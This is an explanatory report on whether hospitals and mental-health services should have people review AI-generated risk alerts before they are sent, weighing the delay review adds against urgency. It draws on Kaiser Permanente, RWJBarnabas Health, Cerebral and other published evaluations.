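# Human review of AI-derived clinical information and the delay it adds to urgent alerts

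## What review before use means, and where the time goes

Human review of AI-derived clinical information means that a person checks what software has found about a patient before anyone relies on it. The software may read a heart recording, a scan, vital signs or old notes, and its output may be a diagnosis, a risk score, a summary or a single extracted fact. Any such output counts as AI-derived clinical information until a person confirms it. Curation is the work of checking, correcting and approving the output, and a review gate is a step that holds it back until a person or a completeness check releases it.

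Gates catch errors and record who approved what. They also take time, which rarely matters for a summary of last year's clinic visits but can matter a great deal when the finding is that a patient is getting worse now. For an urgent finding, a hospital can review it first, send it unreviewed to someone who can act (a direct alert), or send it at once marked as unreviewed and confirm or withdraw it later (a provisional alert). The choice depends partly on how much of the total delay comes from review.

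### One patient, from 02:00 to 04:15

This example uses an invented patient and illustrative times. A woman of 68 is on a general ward two days after bowel surgery. At 02:00 an infection begins to overwhelm her, and her breathing quickens and her blood pressure starts to fall. The hospital has software that scores every patient's risk, a remote nurse who screens the alerts, and a rapid response team of staff with critical-care skills who go to ward patients in trouble.

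| Step | Finished at | Minutes | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: a nurse reaches her on the night round | 02:40 | 40 | Routine care |
| Entry: the nurse types the values into the record | 03:05 | 25 | Administrative |
| Model run: the software recalculates her score | 03:15 | 10 | Technical |
| Review queue: the alert waits for the remote nurse | 03:35 | 20 | Human review (waiting) |
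| Review: the remote nurse reads the chart and approves | 03:43 | 8 | Human review |
| Message: the system pages the response team | 03:45 | 2 | Technical |
| Reading: a team nurse looks at the pager | 03:57 | 12 | Human, but not review |
| Action: the team nurse checks the chart, examines her and gets treatment started | 04:15 | 18 | Clinical care, including a second look at the evidence |

The gate takes 28 of the 135 minutes, about a fifth. It takes nearly half of the 60 minutes that remained at 03:15, when the software could first have raised the alarm. The second figure is better for judging a gate, because no decision about review can recover time that passed before the software had any data. For the same reason, the time budget, which is the time a hospital has to get an alert right, runs from the moment software could raise the alert to the moment action stops helping. Latency is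 a wider measure, running from the event in the patient to the arrival of the information, which took 117 minutes in her case.

### Where real hospitals lose the time

Forty minutes is an optimistic figure for the wait until the next measurement. Many British wards use NEWS2, an early warning score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort* (Iqbal, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) describes the protocol, in which nurses take observations every four to six hours at scores of one to four, hourly from five, and continuously from seven. On the wards studied in *Clinical impact of implementing a rapid-response team*, the interval was six hours, give or take one. A patient who worsens at a random point in a six-hour gap waits three hours on average for the next measurement.

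Typing readings into the record also takes time. *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* (Han, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) compared 249 patients at a Korean cancer hospital before and after the ward's devices began sending most readings to the record wirelessly. The average time from measurement to record fell from 44.7 minutes to 4.3. The time from measurement to the response team's arrival fell less, from 41.8 minutes to 27.5, probably because ward staff could always telephone the team without waiting for the record. Only 37 patients needed the team, so the second comparison is rough.

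Once data are entered, software scores the patient's risk, and hospitals have deliberately made different choices about whether a person reviews that score before the response team is alerted. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into a widely used electronic record. The system recalculates the score every 15 minutes and notifies the response team directly when a patient reaches the highest-risk category, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). At Kaiser Permanente Northern California, nurses review the scores first. Working remotely, they check the scores hourly, read the chart of any patient over the threshold, and contact the hospital's response nurse if the chart supports the score. The response nurse must assess the patient and document the assessment within three hours of the alert, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Advance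 Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile on a US government patient-safety site. Three hours would be far too long for a cardiac arrest, but it is workable at Kaiser because the model aims to warn up to 12 hours ahead.

An alert may go unread after it is sent. In a London surgical unit studied by Iqbal and colleagues, wearable sensors sent alerts to nurses' mobile devices without anyone screening them first. The median time to acknowledgement was 111 minutes, about four times as long as the invented patient's whole review gate, and the longest was 2,146 minutes (nearly 36 hours). This was one short-staffed unit with 78 alerts, so the results can't be generalized to other hospitals. Escalation rules are one remedy. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, the system reminded the nurse if an alert went unanswered for 15 minutes and alerted the senior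 nurse at 30 minutes.

Some delays have nothing to do with reviewing AI output. Even a nurse who knows that a patient meets the criteria for calling the rapid response team may not call. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed nine studies in which staff called late or not at all for between 21% and 57% of patients who met the criteria, with delays from 15 minutes to 24 hours. Hierarchy accounts for some of this. In a survey of Canadian nurses that Difonzo cites, about three quarters said they would alert the responsible doctor before the team.

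So review before use is often not the longest delay, and removing it achieves little if the message then sits unread for two hours. But the delays add up, and a ward that is already slow has less time to spare for another delay.

### The same output as a record entry and as an alert

Suppose the software concludes that the woman probably has sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. The hospital can write "sepsis" into her record, where doctors will read it over the following weeks and years, or it can page someone now.

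An error in the record persists and spreads, partly because clinicians often build today's note by copying yesterday's. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) lists this "copy forward" text, along with late entry, among the reasons notes are a poor source for predicting deterioration. A false diagnosis copied this way can reach the next hospital's summary, and possibly the next model's input, long after anyone remembers where it came from. The American Medical Association's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* similarly warns that an error in an AI-drafted document could interfere with care. For entries like these, waiting an hour for curation does almost no harm and may prevent years of confusion.

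Entries made by people can also be unreliable. Nurses interviewed for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* described filling in assessments at the end of a shift, and giving insulin before the doctor had updated the order while the recorded time still "looks perfect". A timestamp may therefore show when someone typed the entry or should have acted, rather than when they did act. This affects traceability, which is the ability to establish afterwards what produced a piece of information, from which data, and who checked it.

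Alerts are nearly the reverse of record entries. A false alert usually causes no more than a wasted trip for a nurse, though wasted trips add up, while a correct alert becomes less useful with every minute of delay. A hospital can therefore send the page immediately and keep the diagnosis out of the record until someone has checked it. Arguments for universal review are often strongest for records, while many of the objections concern alerts.

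### How fast help stops working

Ventricular fibrillation is a chaotic heart rhythm that pumps no blood, and the treatment is an electric shock. Cell injury begins within 60 to 90 seconds, and irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes without chest compressions, according to *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, followed 3,723 Dutch patients who had a witnessed collapse outside hospital. Each extra minute before the first shock was associated with a 6% lower probability of surviving to leave hospital. If that rate holds, a ten-minute delay would cut the chance of survival by almost half. The first shock stopped the fibrillation in 93% of patients who received it within six minutes and in 75% of those who waited more than 16.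 A queue of the length shown in the table would be unacceptable for this condition.

Reviewers have more time with a stroke alert, but still not much. When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, tissue keeps dying until doctors reopen the artery, and treatments to reopen it work best in the first hours.

Sepsis is treated with antibiotics, but the benefit of giving them quickly is less clear-cut than it is often made out to be. Among 15,317 emergency patients in *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, 35.9% of those who received antibiotics within an hour died in hospital, against 47.4% of those treated later. Most of that gap seems to reflect other differences between the groups. After adjustment for severity of illness and other factors, treatment within the hour was associated with a risk of death only about 6% lower. The risk rose more noticeably when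 treatment came after three hours. *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients* notes that the benefit of speed is clearest in septic shock, where blood pressure collapses, and weaker without it. It also notes that needless antibiotics can cause harm, such as kidney damage and resistant bacteria. According to the systematic review *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever*, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines set a one-hour target for septic shock and probable sepsis, and allow three hours when the diagnosis is uncertain so that doctors can look for other causes.

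If the one-hour limit starts at 03:15, when the software flagged the woman on the ward, treatment at 04:15 uses the full hour, and the review step took 28 minutes of it. With a three-hour limit, the same delay seems acceptable.

Some findings are much less urgent, such as a small nodule with a recommendation to scan again in three months. A two-day review uses about 2% of that time. The greater danger is that the recommendation never reaches anyone who will book the scan, and careful curation of the record helps prevent this.

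### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People usually discuss these choices in terms of a loop, and a chart from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves the output before any action follows. With a human on the loop, the software acts on its own while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. With a human out of the loop, the software decides and acts without human review. AMIA's 2026 *Proposed Policy Positions* calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined". It also argues that having a clinician check output is not enough, given how little the clinician can know at that moment, and calls for people to be involved in designing, approving and monitoring the software too.

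The labels "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are confusing partly because they mean little until someone specifies the action. At Kaiser, a person approves the message before it is sent. At RWJBarnabas, the message goes out without human approval, but clinicians still decide on every treatment, so the human is out of the loop for the message and in it for treatment. An implanted defibrillator detects ventricular fibrillation and delivers the shock itself, so people are out of the loop for both steps.

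A clinician who receives an alert also reviews it. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes how a rounding nurse at Duke's hospitals gets the notification, reads the chart, briefly assesses the patient at the bedside and only then decides whom to call. Staff filter alerts in much the same way on wards without AI. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* explains that some hospitals let senior ward nurses stand down a high NEWS2 score on their own judgement, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* that most current AI tools for clinicians are assistive, so someone must verify each recommendation and accept or reject it. They add that this work must not delay treatment.

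The dispute is about an extra check before sending an alert. Kaiser's version is unusually complete. When Kaiser extended the programme beyond two pilot hospitals, it removed the scores from ward clinicians' screens. *What do we do after the pilot is done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes the remote nurse as "interposed" between the warning system and the response team. The ward therefore sees only the scores that the nurse passes on.

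### Counting true and false alerts

How much the extra check can help depends on how often the software is wrong, and whether it misses patients or raises false alerts. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the software raised an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) measured both for six scores over 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They counted a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward as deterioration. The table scales their counts to 1,000 patients, treating each stay as one patient. NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, is simple enough to work out by hand. eCART is a machine-learning model, and two of the paper's authors hold a patent on it.

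| Per 1,000 patients | NEWS, alert at 7 | NEWS, alert at 5 | eCART, alert at 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Have an alert | 142 | 318 | 129 |
| True alerts | 31 | 39 | 35 |
| False alerts | 111 | 279 | 94 |
| Deteriorate with no alert | 15 | 7 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 84% | 76% |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 12% | 27% |

Lowering the NEWS threshold from 7 to 5 finds eight more patients but produces 168 more false alerts. The better model finds more patients than NEWS at 7 and produces fewer false alerts, but nearly three in four of its alerts are still false. A gate is meant to remove the 94 false alerts without losing any of the 35 true ones, and it cannot help the 11 patients who never had an alert. "False" is slightly harsh for some of the 94, because an alert also counts as false when staff treated the patient in time to avoid intensive care.

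These percentages also depend heavily on how they are measured. In Edelson and colleagues' data, the Epic index at a threshold of 54 had a sensitivity of 54% and a positive predictive value of 24% over whole stays. Arvelo and colleagues sampled one moment per stay at a Tennessee hospital, used a threshold of 60 and a broader definition of deterioration, and found a sensitivity of 15% and a positive predictive value of 8%. Such figures are comparable between products only if they measure the same thing.

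The scores also differ in how much warning they give. The median time from first alert to deterioration was 11 hours for eCART at a threshold of 97, 8 hours for NEWS at a threshold of 7, and 1 hour for the Epic index at a threshold of 54, counting missed patients as zero. A 28-minute review delay would therefore take up 4% of the median warning time with eCART and nearly half of it with the Epic index.

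Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Edelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians assessing written cases were likely to follow an AI model even when it was biased. A reviewer with this tendency adds the full delay of review but removes few of the errors.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many that did not matter. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors described failing to notice alerts, skimming them, and dismissing them by habit. Most of these alerts were pop-ups about drugs and routine tasks, not warnings of collapse, and some doctors found even a quickly dismissed alert a useful reminder. But urgent alerts probably cause fatigue in the same way. Iqbal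 and colleagues suspected that false breathing-rate alarms had contributed to their nurses' slow responses. Sending the false alerts to a remote nurse spares the ward nurses, but the remote nurse then spends the night reading mostly false alerts and may develop the same fatigue.

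## The case for checking every output before it is sent

Most alerts about deteriorating patients are false, so someone has to check each one. People who favour universal review want a trained reviewer to do this with the chart open, so that ward nurses and response teams receive only confirmed alerts. The reviewer can consider information the software lacked. Review also lets the hospital identify who approved each message, and it makes mistakes less likely to enter a record that other clinicians will copy.

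If a reviewer screens out false alerts, a hospital can set a lower alert threshold and find patients it would otherwise miss. When alerts go directly to ward staff, the threshold has to be high because every false alert takes up some of their attention. In Edelson and colleagues' data, lowering the NEWS threshold from 7 to 5 produced 21 more false alerts for each extra patient found. Few wards would accept that many, but a remote team might, provided its reviewers rarely discard a true alert.

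### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

The Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser Permanente Northern California's early warning programme, is the best-documented example. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert when that risk reaches 8%. It uses a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, neurological checks, chronic illnesses and time spent in hospital. Kaiser's researchers fitted the model to about 650,000 hospital stays from 2010 to 2013, of which about 19,000 involved a deterioration.

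The alert threshold is so low that most alerts are bound to be false. The model estimates that a patient who only just reaches it has an 8% chance of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. Even at this threshold, the model detects only 49% of the patients who deteriorate.

The remote nurses can find things in the chart that the model left out. *Piloting Electronic Medical Record–Based Early Detection of Inpatient Deterioration in Community Hospitals* (Escobar, Turk and colleagues, 2016) describes Kaiser's trial of the software in two hospitals, before it introduced remote review. The team found that the software could not obtain diagnoses reliably, so the team used a single equation for all patients, and the score took no account of why someone was in hospital. A probability also does not show what is wrong or how to treat it, and Kaiser's leaders insisted that the team have an answer ready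 for clinicians who asked, "What do we do when we get an alert?"

The software also accounts only partly for patients' own wishes. It skips patients who are receiving comfort care only, but scores those who have declined resuscitation. Vincent Liu, an intensive-care doctor whose team worked on the programme, points out in AMA's *Kaiser Permanente's AI approach puts patients and doctors first* that some deteriorating patients do not want more invasive treatment. For them, the right response to a correct alert may be a conversation about palliative care. Kaiser's protocol allows the patient's doctor to start a rescue plan, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.

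After passing on an alert, the remote nurse reviews it with the hospital's response nurse, according to AHRQ PSNet. The response nurse then consults the patient's doctor and documents the assessment with a standard phrase in the record, so anyone who opens the record later can see who assessed the patient and when. The remote nurse later checks the chart to make sure the evaluation took place. Response nurses have consistently followed the protocol more than 90% of the time.

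The two-hospital pilot, which displayed scores on doctors' own screens, had no such tracking. Escobar and colleagues listed it among the changes they most wanted, partly for legal reasons. They explain that a score in the chart changes the clinical information about that patient, and a doctor who fails to address it may face a malpractice claim. On this reasoning, a score creates a legal risk when many people can see it but nobody is assigned to respond, which is a good argument for showing it first to a designated reviewer.

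But a hospital can know who approved an alert even when the nurse who must act on it doesn't. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse whose day is a composite of real nurses' experiences. A virtual nurse interrupts her as she goes to check on one patient and sends her to another who is at risk of falling. She never learns the virtual nurse's name or location, so she can hardly ask what prompted the warning. The story can't establish how common this is, but it illustrates what Kaiser gains from having its two nurses discuss each case.

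Some Kaiser Permanente doctors use a program that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. Kaiser says doctors review these drafts too before adding them to the patient's record. Checking takes work. The nurse in Wells and Park's story spends part of her shift looking for errors in AI-written chart summaries and orders, and resents how much of her job is now fixing them.

Reducing alert load is a weaker reason for review at Kaiser Permanente than it first appears. In *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality*, the lead researcher says that off-site nurses curate the alerts so that bedside staff "do not get unnecessary interruptions". But the programme handles only about 16,000 alerts a year, according to *What do we do after the pilot is done*, which is 44 a day across 21 hospitals, or about two per hospital. Two alerts a day would probably not have worn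 out a response nurse, even if most were false.

The argument is stronger for systems that send too many alerts. Kaiser's researchers cite an earlier study of an automated version of NEWS, in which clinicians complained of excessive alerts and front-line nurses largely ignored the score. Hospital deaths and intensive care admissions did not change.

### Mortality after the rollout

After the pilot, Kaiser extended the programme to its 19 other hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. The three hospitals where the researchers expected the most deaths and other outcomes went first, in random order. The order of the other 16 depended on practical matters such as geography and the availability of implementation teams.

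The staggered rollout provided a comparison group. The researchers used stored data to identify patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that had not yet started the programme. They added similar patients from the year before the first hospital started, which gave 28,462 comparison stays against 15,487 at hospitals running the programme. They counted every patient who crossed the threshold at a running hospital, whether or not the remote nurse passed the alert on. This makes it a fair test of the nurse's screening, because any deaths that followed a wrongly withheld alert would count against the programme.

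Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients died where the programme was running, against 20.4% in the comparison group. After adjustment for severity of illness, age, diagnosis, general trends over time and other factors, the risk of death was about 16% lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). According to AHRQ PSNet, Kaiser estimates that the programme prevented 520 deaths per year, with an interval of 209 to 831. Mortality did not rise among patients who never triggered an alert, so there was no sign that the extra attention to other patients harmed them.

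This is good evidence that the programme as a whole saved lives, though Kaiser did not randomize individual patients. It is much weaker evidence for the remote nurses in particular, because each hospital introduced them at the same time as the model, standard protocols, training, better access to palliative care and a response nurse who was on duty at all hours with no patients of their own. Kaiser set aside 4.2 full-time posts per hospital for the response role, exactly enough to keep one nurse on duty around the clock if each works 40 hours a week. An experienced nurse who is free to respond might well save lives however the alert arrives.

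None of the 19 hospitals ran the model without the remote nurses, so comparing the hospitals cannot show how much the nurses contributed to the reduction in deaths. The researchers looked for steps that might have led to fewer deaths, but found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments patients received or how often care directives changed. They could not rule out that a general change in the hospitals' culture was responsible.

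The pilot comes closest to a test without nurse screening, since doctors there saw the scores on their own displays every six hours. Escobar and colleagues called its early results favourable, and the hospitals' doctors, who could have asked to end it, agreed to keep it. When the researchers later repeated the main analysis with the two pilot hospitals included, the results were similar. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a New Jersey study in which unscreened alerts were also associated with lower mortality. A large benefit is evidently possible with nurse screening, but it may not depend on it.

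Later results haven't settled the matter. Kaiser Permanente still runs the programme in all 21 hospitals, with nurses reviewing the alerts, and estimates that it saves about 500 lives a year. That figure is so close to the original estimate that it probably comes from the same analysis. The AMA also reports a 10% reduction in high-risk readmissions. Outside Kaiser, *Retrospective evaluation of an automated early warning score in a Dutch hospital* (Bakkes, de Bie and colleagues, 2024) applied the model to past admissions, which can test its predictions but not the work of the remote nurses.

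### Screening messages from people in crisis

Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, has shown how little time a screen can take. Some of its patients message their clinicians when they are thinking of suicide or facing violence at home. Responses to chat messages used to take more than nine hours on average. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the software the company built to find urgent messages.

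The software first looks for 275 words and phrases that often occur in crisis messages. A statistical model then estimates the probability that each remaining message describes a crisis. Every ten minutes, the system posts the likely ones to a chat channel, where crisis specialists read them and mark whether each was flagged correctly. In October 2022, when patients sent 102,471 messages, the waits were as follows.

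| Interval | Daily median |
|---|---|
| From the patient sending the message to the software posting it | 8 to 11 minutes |
| From the post to a specialist triaging it | 0 to 1 minute |
| Whole interval | 8 to 13 minutes |

The human check took a minute at most on a typical day. Cerebral could speed up its alerts far more by running the software more often than by removing the specialists.

The check was this quick partly because there was little to check. About one message in 200 was a real crisis. The software caught 97.5% of these, and 66% of the messages it flagged were real crises. That works out to roughly 800 flagged messages in the month, or little more than one an hour, and most were probably only a few sentences long.

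Cerebral could also set a low threshold. The team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would be willing to read to avoid missing one crisis, and settled on 20 after discussion. That is close to the 21 false alerts per extra patient in the NEWS example. Accepting 20 seems reasonable when a specialist can review a false alarm in about a minute, but it would be much harder to defend if each one sent a nurse across a hospital.

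The improvement from nine hours to about ten minutes may be overstated, because the earlier figure is an average, which a few very long waits can raise a lot, while the later ones are medians. The measured time also ended when a specialist marked the message, which may have been some time before anyone reached the patient. Swaminathan and colleagues left the effect on patients' health to future work.

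A bigger problem for the case for review is that people were already reading the messages when the delay was nine hours. The software shortened the delay by picking out which messages they should read first. Still, staff continued to handle the messages the software had passed over, and they found 17 crises among them. The first filter had missed four of these because they used phrases that weren't on its list, such as "tired of being alive".

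OpenAI applies a similar check in ChatGPT, its consumer chatbot. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name a friend, relative or caregiver whom OpenAI may notify if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must first accept the role. When the software detects a possible risk, the user immediately sees a notice that OpenAI may notify the contact, with suggestions for starting the conversation themselves. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, and OpenAI notifies the contact only if the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious. The message gives the general reason but not what the user wrote.

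The case for checking first is unusually strong here because a false notification tells a person's mother or flatmate that the person may be suicidal, and nobody can take that back. A false alert on a ward wastes a nurse's trip. OpenAI also holds only the message to another person for review, while it notifies the user and suggests calling a crisis line immediately.

OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour, but it gives no actual review times and does not explain what happens when reviewers miss the target. An hour seems long next to Cerebral's one minute, although a chatbot conversation may take much longer to read than a message to a clinic. OpenAI may also have far more cases to review. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT introduces a trusted contact feature for users at risk of self-harm* cites OpenAI's figure of more than one million users a week who express suicidal thoughts, or about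 6,000 an hour. Most will not have named a contact, and the software flags only serious cases. But if one in 100 led to a review, the team would have to read about 60 cases an hour, day and night.

### Fast on average, slow when it matters

The typical review times at Cerebral are reassuring, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest reviews take, and those may well fall on the busiest nights. Kaiser's software recalculates its scores every hour, so alerts can arrive in batches. Suppose one reviewer is on duty and needs eight minutes per chart. If two alerts arrive together, the second is ready after 16 minutes, and if six do, the last is ready after 48. As long as such batches are rare, they will hardly change the monthly median, so a manager who looks only at that figure will miss the delays.

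How much the delay matters depends on the condition. A 48-minute wait uses up 7% of a 12-hour warning, but 80% of the hour that guidelines allow for starting antibiotics in septic shock. The reviewer can take the highest-risk patients first, which helps until several patients are at high risk at once.

Figures from Crisis Text Line, a US service that answers people in crisis by text message, show that the slowest cases can wait much longer than the typical one. Swaminathan and colleagues report that its high-risk texters used to wait a median of 8 minutes, but a quarter of them waited 35 minutes or more. After the service introduced a machine-learning model, the median fell to 3 minutes, but the slowest quarter still waited at least 11 minutes, nearly four times the median.

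Supporters of universal review reply that a hospital can staff the reviews properly and limit how long they take. Kaiser's remote nurses work around the clock and cover 21 hospitals, so a surge at one hospital is unlikely to overwhelm them. Kaiser's researchers concede that many hospitals may not be able to copy this arrangement. A single hospital would need about four full-time nurses to keep one reviewer on duty at all hours, and at Kaiser's alert rate that reviewer would read about two charts a day. The hospital could give the nurse other duties, but then the nurse may be busy when an alert arrives.

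Extra staff don't always keep up with demand. The NAMI HelpLine, a US mental health helpline, tripled its staff as the number of people seeking help rose by nearly 60% between 2019 and 2021. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, it still lost as many as a quarter of its calls.

Time limits work better if they apply to the slowest reviews as well as the typical ones. Kaiser's three-hour limit for the response nurse's assessment applies to each alert, and compliance above 90% is impressive for a large organization. But if the remote nurses passed on all 16,000 alerts a year, a 10% shortfall would mean 1,600 late or undocumented responses. The real number must be lower because the nurses stop some alerts, but it could still be in the hundreds.

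Time limits can also damage the work they are meant to speed up. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), nurses who answer Kaiser's advice line complain that surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety. Seven current and former nurses described managers routinely criticizing staff who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, according to KVIA's republished version of the story, *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026). These nurses do a different job from those who review alerts, but a reviewer under the same pressure would probably read less of each chart. The review would then still delay alerts but lose much of the accuracy that justified the delay.

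A time limit also needs a rule for what happens when a reviewer misses it. If the alert keeps waiting, the limit does not help that patient, but if the hospital sends the alert unreviewed, it is no longer checking every output first.

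## The case for sending urgent alerts straight to those who can act

A hospital that sends alerts unreviewed when their review is overdue already trusts the response team to sort true alerts from false ones. People who favour direct alerts would have the team do this for every urgent alert. The team has to examine the patient anyway, and a bedside examination is a better check than another reading of the chart. The chart may be an hour out of date, and a remote nurse reviewing it can't see that a patient is struggling to finish a sentence.

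On this view, human screening delays every true alert and risks discarding some of them. Suppose the software alerts on 76% of the patients who deteriorate, as eCART did in Edelson and colleagues' data, and a reviewer wrongly discards one true alert in 20. The response team then hears about 72% of those patients. For every 1,000 patients, nearly two more deteriorate without a warning, in addition to the 11 the software missed. The reviewer can't offset this loss by finding patients the software missed, because the reviewer reads only the charts it flagged.

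Human review can also use up most of the time an alert saves. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomized project with 598 sepsis patients in one emergency department. The software flagged probable sepsis and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours with standard care, and patients spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5). A 28-minute human review like the one in the invented example would have used up two thirds of the 42 minutes saved. In a Thai trial described in the same paper, an alert cut the median time from triage to antibiotics by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, so almost any human review would have cancelled out the saving.

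Supporters can also point to evidence that warnings can get lost when someone has to pass them on. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports on two wards of a Welsh hospital where staff were supposed to alert the rapid response team when a patient's early warning score reached 6. In the first year, 755 patients reached that score, but the team heard about only 304 patients. The hospital then installed monitors that calculated the scores and paged the ward nurses and the team together. After that, the team heard about 365 patients, although the number reaching the score was almost the same. Deaths fell from 8.1% of patients to 6.5%, and cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2.

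Many patients over the threshold still didn't reach the team, partly because the system sent no pages for palliative patients and scored some people with chronic lung disease on a different scale. The hospital also introduced wireless sensors at the same time, and doctors wrote more do-not-resuscitate orders, which can reduce the number of recorded arrests without saving anyone. The scores came from a simple points system rather than AI, but the first-year figures suggest that many alerts can be lost when people have to pass them on.

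### Direct alerts in 11 New Jersey hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health has the largest programme of this kind with published results. In February 2023 it set up a committee to test the Epic Deterioration Index at its main hospital, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. After reviewing how often alerts fired and for which patients, the committee made the system less sensitive. It then chose to alert the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor, to spare them administrative work and avoid delays. The team receives a text message with the main reason for the alert.

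The hospitals kept some screening but automated it. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes rules that block an alert if the patient is already receiving intensive-care-level treatment or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. A remote nurse would presumably discard many of the same alerts, but the software can do it without making alerts wait in a queue for review.

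The main study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients, those who scored above about 60 out of 100, and compared outcomes before and after the hospitals introduced the system. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, which corresponds to 24% lower odds of death. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds were 18% lower, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients.

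The share of high-risk stays in which staff activated the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, which is reassuring because many false alerts could have filled intensive care beds with people who did not need them. Even with direct alerts, staff did not activate the team in more than 60% of high-risk stays. The blocking rules probably account for some of these. In others, the responders may have done the reviewer's job themselves by checking the alert and deciding that the patient didn't need the team.

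How much of the fall in deaths came from the alerts is harder to determine. The adjusted odds imply about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while activations rose by about 12 per 100. If the extra activations explained the whole improvement, about one in four would have saved a life, which seems implausibly high. Earlier activation for patients who would have seen the team anyway could account for part of the improvement. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm", and the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the electronic record and the automatic notifications.

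Other changes may have helped too. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a news summary from a nursing leadership organization, mentions that the hospitals introduced a sepsis alert and a process for learning from patient deaths. Mortality could also have fallen because the high-risk group changed. If nurses started measuring vital signs more often once they knew about the score, the software would have caught more brief, harmless abnormalities, and patients with a better outlook would have entered the group. Risk adjustment can only partly correct for this.

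### A weak score and a promising result

The Epic index, which New Jersey uses, did badly in a comparison of six scores. Edelson and colleagues measured how often each score ranked a patient who was about to deteriorate above one who wasn't. Random guessing would do so half the time. eCART did so 89.5% of the time, NEWS 82.9% and the Epic index 80.8%, which beat only an older hand-calculated score. The Epic index also had the lowest positive predictive value of the six at both the moderate-risk and high-risk thresholds. Two of the researchers have a stake in eCART, but that doesn't explain why the Epic index also did worse than NEWS.

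At a threshold of 65, the index would have found only 30% of the deteriorations in the data, and at 54 it would have found 54%. New Jersey's threshold is between the two, so the system there may well miss half or more of the patients who deteriorate, and sending alerts faster would not help those patients.

The comparison may slightly understate the index's accuracy. Clinicians could see its scores, and response nurses at four of the seven sites received alerts on their phones, so successful early treatment may have made some correct alerts count as false. But Edelson and colleagues found similar results at the hospitals with and without phone alerts, so the effect was probably small.

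The programme appears to save lives despite its mediocre score, possibly because getting an expert to the bedside matters more than choosing exactly the right patients. Alternatively, the score may have contributed little and the training may have produced most of the benefit. Either way, it is hard to decide whether a person should screen the alerts first. Screening could remove many false alerts, but the index's median warning of one hour leaves little time for it.

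A study at Stanford Hospital provides better evidence that alerts from this index change what happens to patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examined an alert that went to a patient's nurse and doctor at the same time when the score reached 65, without anyone screening it first. The two then met briefly to check the alert and work through a checklist of possible causes. They had to consider preventive steps, but the protocol did not require any particular treatment.

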